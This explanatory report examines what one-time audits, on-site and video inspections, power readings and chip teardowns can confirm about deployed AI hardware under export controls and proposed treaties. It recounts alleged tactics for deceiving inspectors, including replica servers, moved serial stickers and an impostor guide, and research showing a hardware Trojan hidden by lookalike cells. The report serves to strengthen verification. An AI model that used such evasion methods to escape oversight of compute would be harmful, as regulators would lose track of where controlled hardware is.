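# What a One-Time Audit Can Confirm About the Hardware and Configuration of a Deployed AI System

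## What is a point-in-time audit, and what is a deployed configuration?

Large AI systems run on specialised chips, mounted in servers that operators keep by the hundred or the thousand in data centres. Governments, manufacturers and customers sometimes want to know whether this equipment is what they approved and whether it is where its owner declared it to be. To find out, they send someone to look, take a unit apart, or read the records of who made and sold each part. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) takes a broad definition of auditing from a recent book, and all of these checks fit it. It defines an audit as a systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that attach to an AI system.

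A point-in-time audit is a check whose finding applies only to the date on which the auditor made it. Most hardware inspections are of this kind because inspectors don't stay on site. Their clients usually care about the deployed configuration, which is the chips, boards, firmware, software, model and settings that make up an AI system in use. That configuration spans many machines, and parts of it can change within minutes of the inspector leaving.

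*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to verify rules on AI chips, rates periodic and surprise inspections as deployable today, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The survey also cites a four-level scale of audit assurance by Miles Brundage and colleagues. The top level would combine short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. Brundage and colleagues consider this level not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, so an inspection today cannot provide it.

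### Who inspects AI hardware, and why

Export controls are the main setting for these audits. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers controls on goods with both civil and military uses, has limited foreign access to advanced AI chips since 2022. Restricted Nvidia chips still reach China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced some of the routes, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. Diversion is the usual term for moving controlled hardware to an unauthorised place or user, and export inspectors visit data centres mainly to check for it.

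Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, sorts checks by what they verify (where the chips are, who has them, what they are used for) and names three actors who could carry them out: BIS, the exporting company, or an independent auditor accredited by BIS. No such accreditation exists yet. Because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, Avellar recommends on-site inspection only for high-risk exports. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, proposes requiring importers of certain classes of goods to hire an accredited private auditor, who would look for diversion through site visits and other methods.

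An exporter's compliance team may inspect voluntarily or because BIS made inspection a condition of the export. According to a summary by the law firm Finnegan, a rule that BIS issued in January 2026 requires a company seeking a licence to certify that no diversion occurs and to provide independent US testing of the chips' performance. These requirements need different evidence, because a laboratory's measurement of a chip before it ships doesn't show where the chip will be in a year.

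Some buyers inspect hardware because they are not allowed to accept certain parts. A public body that has to keep one manufacturer's components out of its equipment may care much more about what is soldered onto a server's boards than about where the server is located.

Treaty inspectors for AI exist only in proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft article under which states would accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at their declared computing clusters. Such proposals focus on hardware because people can count it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists measurable properties such as operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, and notes that only a few companies have the relevant computing power.

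### The layers of a configuration

From here on, we use the example of an invented operator with 10,000 accelerators, which are chips or boards built for AI computation. They are installed in 1,250 servers, eight to a server, at four sites. Site A holds 500 servers (4,000 accelerators), B holds 375 (3,000), C holds 250 (2,000) and D holds 125 (1,000). The operator may use only approved accelerators and must keep them at the declared sites. It has given the inspectors a declared inventory, its own list of what it holds and where.

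| Layer | What it is | What a visiting inspector can see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The silicon that does the computing, inside a protective package | Markings on the package, once someone removes the cooling; the silicon itself stays hidden |
| Accelerator | The board or module that carries the chip and its memory | A label and serial number, once someone opens the server |
| Server | The case that holds eight accelerators, with ordinary processors, storage and network links | The case, its label and its place in the rack |
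| Site | One data centre | The rooms that the operator opens |
| Fleet | Every server at all four sites | Nothing at one glance; only the list, and whatever several visits add up to |
| Firmware | Low-level code that the hardware stores and runs when it starts | A version number on a screen |
| Software | Operating system, drivers and programs | Whatever a screen displays |
| Model | The trained network, stored as a very large set of numbers | A file name, perhaps a file size |
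| Settings | The instructions, limits and filters under which the model runs | Whatever a screen displays |

The layers from chip to fleet are physical. An inspector can touch a server, and replacing one takes people on site, tools and usually a vehicle. The inspector can only read the layers from firmware to settings from a display on a machine that the operator controls. An administrator can also change these layers remotely.

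Accountants who examine data centres draw the boundary even wider. *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (Journal of Accountancy, 2011) includes the physical environment, hardware, application and operating software, people, procedures and data in a "system". People and procedures are not part of the deployed configuration as defined here, but they determine who can open a rack, so they matter as soon as an audit makes any claim about time.

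Audited hardware means the units that inspectors examined, and fielded hardware means all the units in use. If 10,000 accelerators are in use and an inspector opens 20 servers at site A and checks all 160 accelerators in them, the audited hardware is 1.6 per cent of the fielded hardware.

### Four claims that an audit may make

When someone reports that the hardware "checked out", they could be making any of four claims. Identity is the claim that a unit matches its label and papers, for example that the module in this slot is the approved accelerator and not another product in the same housing. Existence is the claim that every item on the operator's list is present. Completeness is the claim that nothing is missing from the list. Continuity is the claim that nothing has changed since the last check.

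Financial auditing rules distinguish existence from completeness. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public-company audits, defines existence as whether assets exist "at a given date." It treats completeness, whether the accounts include everything they should, as a separate assertion. Under the standard, the relevance of evidence depends on when the auditor performs the test and whether it is designed to detect overstatement or understatement.

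The direction of a check matters just as much in a server hall. Suppose an inspector at site D works down the list and finds all 125 servers. That tests for overstatement and supports existence. But if the operator also keeps 40 unlisted servers in a rented room across town, repeating the check will never reveal them, because the inspector only looks for servers on the list. To test completeness, the inspector has to start from the racks and check whether each server is on the list. Even that catches unlisted servers only in the rooms the inspector enters, so finding the rented room requires information from outside the site.

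People who design verification for AI treaties divide the problem the same way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses of large-scale computing from establishing that there are no undeclared ones. For the second task, verifiers must both account for the use of the data centres they know about and establish that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Nuclear inspectors similarly verify that a state's declaration is both correct and complete.

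A count can be correct even when the units are not the ones listed. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British security think tank BISI, describes how an operator shows inspectors non-functional replica servers and sends the real ones elsewhere. At site D, the inspector would count 125 cases against 125 lines and find no discrepancy. The existence claim is false here too, since the list specifies working servers with approved accelerators, but somebody has to examine the units to discover that. The opposite error is as easy to make, because a laboratory that proves one accelerator from site D genuine has established nothing about the other 999.

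Unlike the other three, continuity is a claim about a period of time. An inspector may correctly establish identity, existence and completeness on 3 March, and the operator may remove forty servers the next day, so continuity needs different checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, gives the main purpose of cameras in a data centre as ensuring that nobody removes, adds or modifies chips to get around the rules. If the cameras work perfectly from March to June, inspectors may conclude that the contents of the room have not changed. This evidence would not correct mistakes in the March inspection, so any replicas the inspector mistook for real chips would still be there in June.

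An operator whose list passes an existence check without errors probably keeps careful records, so its other claims are less likely to contain accidental mistakes. The check is much weaker evidence against deliberate diversion, because a person who plans to move forty servers has every reason to keep the remaining paperwork perfect and knows roughly what the inspector will ask to see.

### "As of" a date, or over a period

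Auditors have a standard way of stating how much time an opinion covers. The clearest version comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for examinations of cloud providers, payroll processors and other firms that do work for clients. AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* defines SOC as a suite of services that certified public accountants may provide in connection with an organisation's controls. A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch a failure, such as requiring two signatures before a server leaves the building. A SOC 2 report concerns controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, and it comes in two types.

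In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the description of the system and on whether the design of the controls is suitable "as of a specified date", according to Bourke's *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC* (2016), an article in the AICPA's journal. A Type 2 report contains the same opinions and adds one on whether the controls operated effectively "throughout a specified period", along with the auditor's tests and their results. Bourke is describing SOC 1, which concerns financial reporting, but notes that SOC 2 offers the same choice. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, management must also assert in writing that the description presents the system as it was throughout the period and that the controls worked throughout, according to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement that Blanco and Best filed with the US Department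 of Labor on the cybersecurity of health benefit plans.

A customer reading the invented operator's Type 1 report, dated 3 March, would learn that the two-signature rule existed on that day and would keep servers from leaving unnoticed if staff followed it. The report would not cover whether staff did follow it. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the auditor might take a sample of server departures from the log and check each one for both signatures.

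An opinion over a period covers more time than a visit does, but it relies more on the operator's own records. The opinion concerns a procedure, and readers infer from it that the servers stayed put, but the auditor has not watched the servers for six months. If someone carries a server out through a side door and doesn't record it, the log has no entry for the auditor to sample. PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires auditors who use information from the company to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over it, and an unrecorded removal makes this difficult.

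Even if the inspector watches employees count the servers, the resulting evidence is, in the words of the PCAOB standard, "limited to the point in time at which the observation takes place". The standard adds that people may perform a procedure differently because someone is observing them.

Management chooses which services a SOC 2 report covers, so an operator could in principle commission a report on site A alone. For a Type 2 report, management also chooses the length of the period. When the AICPA introduced these reports in 2011, the Journal of Accountancy explained that there was no generally accepted minimum, only a requirement that the period be long enough for the auditor to form an opinion. That opinion doesn't cover anything after the period ends. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, says in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should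 know* that a SOC 2 report is not a certification and that firms should repeat the work every year, because "things can change over time".

Pawlicki's main worry in that interview is commercial. Some software vendors have allegedly promised customers clean opinions in advance and drafted boilerplate reports, which an accountant then signed without doing any work. Such a report is worthless even if it includes the words "throughout the period." The export auditors in Grunewald's proposal would face similar pressure because the importers they inspect would also hire them, so their reliability would depend heavily on how strictly BIS accredited and oversaw them.

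## What can an on-site inspection confirm?

An on-site inspection confirms that certain objects were in certain rooms on the day of the visit. What else it confirms depends on what the inspectors do with those objects. Avellar and Grunewald's paper on near-term checks describes a procedure that inspectors could follow with or without advance notice to the operator. Suppose two BIS inspectors follow it at site A, where the hypothetical operator declares 500 servers holding a total of 4,000 accelerators.

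### The visit, step by step

Before the inspectors visit, the operator uploads its export licence, a statement of who will use the chips and for what, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and its shipping and receiving logs. It also provides the names and credentials of the people who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors can then check whether the documents agree. If the inventory lists 500 servers but the receiving logs show only 460 arrivals, they can ask about the difference before they travel. Agreement is weaker evidence than a discrepancy, because the operator wrote most of the documents and could have made them match.

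If the inspectors count 500 servers at the site, they confirm that the racks hold 500 cases that look like the right servers. They get the figure of 4,000 accelerators by multiplying that count by eight, which assumes that each case holds eight accelerators of the approved kind.

Next, the inspectors take a random sample of chips and compare their serial numbers with the numbers reported to BIS. They might open 20 servers and read the labels on all 160 accelerators inside. They should draw the sample after they arrive, since an operator who knew the selection in advance could prepare only those servers. Matching numbers confirm that the labels are the expected ones, but the inspectors still have to assume that each label belongs to the accelerator it is on. They can only infer what the other 480 servers contain, and how reliable that inference is depends on the size of the sample and how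 they drew it.

Avellar and Grunewald also want inspectors to physically probe the equipment to make sure it works, and to check labels and serial-number stickers for signs of tampering. They don't prescribe a test. Lights and fan noise show little more than that a machine has power. A better test is to have the server run a short standard calculation whose running time on the approved accelerator the inspectors already know. A non-working replica can't finish it, and a much slower chip in the right housing would take too long. A different chip of similar speed could pass, however, so the test can narrow down what a unit is but not confirm it.

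During the visit, the inspectors take photographs that record the time and place, capture screenshots of the operator's inventory system, and store both in a BIS database. The photographs preserve what the inspectors saw, so a colleague can compare them with next year's photographs of the same rack, but they can't show the inside of a closed server. A screenshot is less direct evidence about the hardware, because it shows what one of the operator's employees entered.

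The final report lists how many chips the inspectors verified, their serial numbers, any discrepancies, the operator's explanations or proposed corrections, and recommendations. BIS may use the report to plan later inspections or when considering whether to renew the operator's licence. Readers rely on the inspectors to have recorded the 500 servers they counted separately from the 160 accelerators whose serial numbers they read, because a line such as "site A verified" would hide the difference.

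### Why inspectors need a record made beforehand

Inspectors can confirm that site A contains the right chips only if they have a record of which chips should be there, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. The records BIS holds today are poorly suited to this. Licence applications and export filings give quantities and end users, but they show cumulative shipments over the years and do not track what is on site now.

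Suppose the filings show 1,300 servers sent to the invented operator since 2023, while the operator declares 1,250. The other 50 may have broken down and gone to a recycler, or somebody may have sold them. An inventory log would help show which happened, but BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require one. Data Center Validated End Users, which are operators that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. BIS could extend those requirements to other operators.

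It also matters who made the record. If the inspectors compare the servers at site A with a list that the operator wrote last week, they learn only whether the list matches what is there. An operator that received 520 servers and resold 20 would list the remaining 500. The manufacturer's list of serial numbers would reveal the missing 20, because the manufacturer recorded them before shipping the servers. This works as long as nobody at the manufacturer is helping the operator.

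Even a rough expectation of a facility's contents can be useful to an inspector. Avellar and Grunewald consider an inspector who has no serial numbers to check and knows only that a facility should hold a very large number of chips. If the building does not or could not hold that many, a violation is likely and an investigation is justified.

### From a sticker to a running chip

A sticker is the least reliable place to read a serial number, because someone could print a copy or soften the glue and move the original to another machine.

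A data-centre accelerator also stores its serial number electronically and reports it to management software when it runs. This number is harder to fake than a printed label because the operator needs a working machine, and if the accelerator inside is not the listed one, someone has to alter either the stored number or the program that displays it. Altering the program is not very hard for an operator with full control of the machine, but inspectors can make it harder by starting the server from their own drive. They can also compare the electronic number with the label, and the two will not match if the sticker came from another unit.

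A signed reply is stronger evidence. The inspectors send the accelerator an unpredictable number, and the accelerator returns it signed with a secret key built into that one chip. This check, called attestation, takes more time and resources than checking serial numbers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first and then confirming with attestation by a powered-on chip. To fake the reply, a cheat would have to extract the key or pass the inspectors' number to the genuine chip elsewhere and relay its answer. The inspectors can block most relaying by disconnecting the server from every network before they send the number.

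Both methods require a server that is switched on, so they are hard to use on equipment that is still in boxes. An eight-accelerator server needs far more power than an ordinary wall socket provides. Inspectors at a warehouse would have to bring a suitable power supply or take a few servers to a building that has one.

### What a power reading adds

An inspector can check a whole hall at once by measuring its power consumption. Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100 accelerators, draws about 10 kilowatts (kW) at most. If all 500 servers at site A are DGX H100s running at full load, they draw 500 × 10 kW = 5,000 kW, or 5 megawatts (MW).

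A power reading sets a minimum on the number of working servers. Suppose the meter for the server rooms shows 3.5 MW. Since no server can draw more than 10 kW, at least 350 of them must be running, provided that nothing else on the circuit uses power. A hall of 500 non-working replicas would draw almost nothing. An operator could raise the reading with electric heaters, but 3.5 MW of heaters would be hard to hide from an inspector walking through the hall.

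Small losses are much harder to detect. If ten of the 500 servers (2 per cent) are missing, the maximum power draw falls by 100 kW to 4.9 MW. But servers rarely all run at full power, and a reading of 3.5 MW is equally consistent with 500 servers at 70 per cent of their maximum and 490 servers at 71.4 per cent. If the load at site A normally moves between 60 and 80 per cent during the day as jobs start and finish, the power draw varies by 1 MW, ten times what the missing servers would have drawn at full power.

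The inspectors could ask the operator to run every server at full load for ten minutes and check whether the servers draw 5.0 MW or 4.9 MW. The difference is 200 watts for each of the 500 declared servers, and slower fans in a cooler room might account for much of it. Metering each rack separately works better. With four servers to a rack, one missing server lowers the rack's maximum power draw by a quarter, which is hard to mistake for ordinary variation in a full-load test. However, the operator usually owns the rack meters. The electricity company's meter is more independent, but it typically measures the entire site, including the cooling.

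A power reading is also a poor guide to what the chips are doing. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, classifying chip activity from power consumption is likely to be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to mislead the verifiers. This limitation matters less for an export inspection, which mainly checks whether the chips are there.

### The Super Micro case

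A criminal case in New York provides an unusually detailed account of an attempt to deceive hardware inspectors. In March 2026 prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a server manufacturer based in California. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns people associated with it. The account below consists of allegations. One of the men has since pleaded guilty, and the other two have not been tried.

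According to a Department of Justice press release from that month, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Many of the servers travelled from the United States to Company-1 through the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for customers in China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

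According to Nonproarchive's summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, the servers contained Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 accelerators. As Company-1's orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

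*Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) describes the three inspections that followed, based on the indictment. For the first, in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's staff. Super Micro scheduled a stricter audit for August 2025, and the defendants prepared by filling Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas of the servers. The Department of Justice says there were thousands of replicas, while Gerut says there were hundreds. Sun expected to need about 100 people, as well as forklift operators. After the audit, Sun texted Liaw that it had run smoothly and had included 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw answered "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

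At least one of the auditors had not been in the warehouses. The Californian broadcaster KION reported that Sun allegedly gave this auditor photographs and videos of the replicas while the auditor was enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

The third inspection, in December 2025, was a post-shipment verification, in which a BIS officer checks goods after export. Before the officer arrived, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the replicas back in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them at work. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions.

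The Department of Justice describes this only as an "attempt" to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether the officer believed any of it. Prosecutors unsealed the charges about three months later. The deception seems to have worked in the August audit, but at least one auditor relied on pictures that a suspect had supplied. The case is therefore poor evidence on whether the replicas could have fooled a careful inspector who saw them in person.

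Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Sun made the plea under a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang has not appeared in court, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after a defence lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro, according to Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026).

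Super Micro is not a defendant. Its independent directors led an investigation that found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. An earlier internal investigation, in 2024, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company knew of diversion. Gerut notes that, according to the dates in the court records, the alleged smuggling was already under way at the time.

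The identity claim failed in the August audit, though the count could still be correct. Reading all 2,107 stickers would have added little to reading twenty, because the same people had prepared them all. The table compares the checks an inspector in the warehouse could have made.

| Check | Likely result with the replicas |
|---|---|
| Count the boxes | Pass |
| Read the serial numbers on the stickers | Pass, if the defendants had attached the expected ones |
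| Examine the stickers for tampering | Uncertain; heat and fresh glue may leave creases or residue |
| Compare the guides' credentials with names supplied in advance | Might expose "Michael", but not the replicas themselves |
| Open the case | Depends on how much of the interior the makers had copied |
| Switch the server on and run a calculation | Fail |
| Ask an accelerator for a signed reply | Fail |
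| Measure the building's power draw | No help, because genuine servers in boxes draw nothing either |

If every unit was a replica, switching on any one of them would have revealed a replica. If the defendants had mixed replicas with genuine servers, the inspectors would have had to test more units, chosen at random.

Checking the buyer's electricity supply might have raised suspicion without anyone examining the hardware. At an assumed $300,000 per server, $2.5 billion buys roughly 8,300 servers, which at 10 kW each need about 83 MW. Few buildings have that much power available. An auditor could have asked Company-1 where it intended to install the servers and then visited the site. The alleged false leases suggest that the defendants expected to be asked about the location.

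### Inspecting by video

Relying on photographs and videos supplied by a suspect is a badly designed form of remote inspection. Avellar and Grunewald describe a better one, the auditor-directed walkthrough, in which a member of the operator's staff carries a camera through the data centre while the auditor watches live and decides where to go. The auditor sees the outside of the building, the server rooms, the rack labels and the serial numbers, and can have particular racks or servers opened. Afterwards, the auditor compares what they saw with the export and inventory records. Because nobody has to travel, the auditor can do these inspections more often than on-site ones.

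Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of video as medium and on-site inspection as high. A high rating means that all the adversaries they consider would find the check difficult to evade, including buyers with links to a state and firms that exist mainly to broker illegal sales. A medium rating means that a sophisticated actor could find a way around it. The ratings are based on judgement, not empirical testing. The high rating for on-site visits seems right only if the inspectors switch equipment on. If they just count cases and read labels, the methods that the Super Micro defendants allegedly used could deceive them, and medium would be a fairer rating.

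Many video safeguards are meant to detect a false feed. Software can generate a convincing live picture of a compliant data centre, so the auditor should control the encrypted connection and make requests that staff could not have rehearsed, such as holding up a code the auditor has just given them. The camera should also attach signed time and location data. Avellar and Grunewald accept that these measures make spoofing harder but don't rule it out.

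These safeguards would not have exposed the replicas, which were solid objects in real warehouses. Genuine live video would have shown rows of the manufacturer's boxes. The auditor would still have needed someone to unpack a server and switch it on, and in a video inspection that person works for the operator. A signed reply is useful because it can reach the auditor over a network. The auditor still has to confirm that the chip that signed it is the one on the screen, which is much easier for an inspector on site, who can unplug the network cable.

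Another proposal by Avellar and Grunewald spares inspectors the journey by having owners send in their chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those accelerators to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time, and the examination would take place away from the operator's premises and staff.

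The burden on operators would probably be small. In a study of 1,056 accelerators at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, hardware and memory faults already led to the replacement of about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, the invented operator would replace 45 of its 10,000 chips a year. The burden on the government would be larger, because BIS would first have to build a registry of chips and their owners, and the staff who receive the parcels would need training to recognise a replica or a genuine chip with another chip's serial number.

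## What does taking hardware apart show?

In a teardown, a laboratory takes an accelerator apart to examine what the label and housing don't show. This identifies the parts inside that one unit, often the companies that made them, and sometimes the patterns in the silicon. The most detailed methods destroy the unit, so a laboratory can't use them on accelerators that will stay in service.

### From the case to the silicon

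Suppose the inspectors at site A pick a few accelerators and take them to a laboratory. The technicians can stop at any level in the table, depending on what they need to know. The first four times listed are approximate.

| Level | What it can reveal | What it takes | The unit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | Missing, extra or substituted boards | Hand tools; under an hour | Can go back into service |
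| Reading the chip markings | The claimed maker and part number, often a packaging date | Removing the cooling; under an hour | Can usually go back |
| X-ray | The number, size and position of the pieces of silicon; parts hidden inside the board | A laboratory X-ray machine; minutes to hours | Usually survives |
| Removing the package | The size and layout of the silicon, and any maker's marks on it | Acid or milling; hours to days | Unfit for service |
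| Imaging the silicon | Individual logic circuits | An electron microscope; a day or more per square millimetre | Destroyed |
| Comparing the image with a trusted reference | Differences between the intended chip and the real one | A design file or a known genuine chip; hours of computing | Already destroyed |

The first two levels do little to catch a careful cheat. Opening the case exposes an empty housing or the wrong board, but the markings on a chip can be faked, like any other label. Sellers of counterfeit electronics sand off the original print and apply a new part number.

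An X-ray is harder to fool, because the technicians can compare the image with one of an approved accelerator. The comparison would reveal an empty package or a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) of the wrong size. The circuits are far too small for a laboratory X-ray machine. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) notes that X-ray imaging at that scale has so far needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that can fill a large building. Infrared imaging also leaves the chip intact, but its resolution is too low.

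Technicians therefore have to destroy the chip to see its circuits. They dissolve or mill away the package to expose the die. The logic circuits lie in the lowest layers, so they work from the back, milling and etching away the silicon until the circuits show. They then photograph the surface with a scanning electron microscope, and software stitches thousands of pictures into one image.

To judge whether everything in that image belongs on the chip, the technicians need a trusted reference, either the designer's layout file or a "golden" chip that they believe to be genuine. The layout file is better, because a golden chip from the same factory may contain the same alteration. Chip designers guard these files closely, so an export inspector would need help from Nvidia or whichever company designed the accelerator.

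### How well imaging finds an altered chip

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, such as a kill switch or a hidden way to leak data. Someone could add one at the factory or by intercepting the design on its way there. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether imaging would reveal such changes on chips of four generations. Engineers name each generation by a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means smaller circuits.

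The red team made the alterations and the blue team looked for them. *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, explains that the red team altered the layout files because nobody can rewire a finished chip. The blue team, which did not know what the changes were or where to look, faced the same task as if the files were correct and a factory had changed the chips. Each chip differed from its file in ten places. In four, the chip had a logic cell (a small group of transistors that performs one operation, such as AND) where the file showed only filler. In the other six, it had a different logic cell from the one in the file.

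| Generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to check each one by eye. Dust caused some of these false alarms. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells.

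All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Either the images were too poor to tell those cells apart, and a better microscope would help, or the cells look alike. To find out which, Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images. They combined up to 50 examples of each type of cell, which removed most of the noise, and compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connectors that show up as bright spots. Their method caught all the original changes, including the three that the blue team had missed.

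They also found cells that they could not tell apart however much noise they removed. The 28 nm chip's library, the catalogue of cells its designers built it from, contained five pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one such pair each. Many of the most similar pairs do opposite things, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it.

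An attacker who knows about these pairs can exploit them. Dorschel and colleagues took the design of Ibex, a small processor core, and swapped two cells in a 28 nm version. The swap made the circuit that controls access to protected memory always allow it, so any program could have read the cryptographic keys stored there. They did not manufacture the chip, but their existing microscope images of the cells showed that the swap would not be visible. Imaging methods that reveal the chemical treatment of the silicon might distinguish some of the pairs, but they are much more expensive. Designers of sensitive chips can also avoid using the lookalike cells.

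Both studies assume that the layout file can be trusted. If the designer put in a back door, it would be in both the file and the chip, so comparing them would show no difference.

Size is a more practical obstacle for AI hardware. The imaged areas were between one and two square millimetres, while the die of an Nvidia H100 is about 814. At the pace of the 28 nm scan, roughly 37 hours per square millimetre, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, to image a single H100. The H100's circuits are also much smaller than 28 nm, so they would require sharper images. Puschner and colleagues consider the method scalable to large chips, and a laboratory could use faster microscopes, run several at once or image only the most sensitive areas. Even so, nobody is likely to do this for dozens of accelerators as part of an export inspection.

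### The Huawei Ascend teardowns

Finding out who made a chip takes much less work than proving that nobody altered it. The Chinese company Huawei designs AI accelerators under the name Ascend. Since 2020, US rules have cut it off from advanced foreign chip factories, including those of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*.

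Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (October 2024) reported that TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, had taken apart at least one of Huawei's top accelerators and found an Ascend 910B chip that TSMC had manufactured.

Factories leave traces of their methods in the silicon, so analysts can identify the maker by comparing a die with earlier ones. In *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop*, for example, TechInsights attributed another Huawei processor, the Kirin 9006C, to TSMC with high confidence because its wiring layers and manufacturing process matched those of a chip the firm had already analysed.

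Such a match leaves some doubt. When the 910B finding came out, heise online's *Surprise* listed as one possibility that SMIC, a Chinese chip manufacturer, could copy TSMC's technology more precisely than expected. That became much less likely within days. TSMC had suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose orders matched the die in the 910B, according to a Reuters report in Taipei Times (2024). Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and Reuters could not determine how the die had reached Huawei's product.

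The teardown settled who made the die, and TSMC's order records pointed to a customer. Taking more 910Bs apart would not have answered any of the questions that The Korea Times (2024) listed as still open, including how long the customer had worked with TSMC, how much it had bought and whether the dies had reached Huawei through that customer.

The estimates of quantity came from other kinds of evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* says that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the number of dies at more than two million, based on what government officials said. A Chinese forum's copy of a Bloomberg article, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, gives a later estimate of 2.9 million from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The gap between the two figures shows how uncertain both are.

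A teardown can sometimes help date a chip. TechInsights found that the Kirin 9006C's package dated from week 35 of 2020, just before TSMC says it stopped supplying Huawei, although the laptop went on sale more than three years later. The processor therefore came from an old stockpile and was not evidence of a new breach. But a packaging date shows only the latest the die inside could have been made. A company can store bare dies for years before packaging them, so a recent package may contain old silicon.

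This mattered for Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, which combines two 910B dies. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had finished its first analyses of a 910C. In October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that multiple samples contained TSMC dies, along with parts from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Examining the dies could not show whether TSMC's silicon was still reaching Huawei a year after the Sophgo affair, because two dies of the same design from the same production line look alike even if the factory made them two years apart.

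According to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, TSMC replied that the 910C appeared to use the dies from the 2024 analysis and not "a more recently manufactured die". That fits the stockpile estimates, but TSMC has an obvious interest in saying so.

US regulators have since made factories more responsible for checking chip designs. Under a BIS rule from November 2026, factories can no longer rely on a customer's own specifications to judge how powerful a design is, according to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. A factory that checks the design itself could stop a restricted chip before anyone has to find it in a teardown, but it may still not learn who the final user is.

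### From a few units to a fleet
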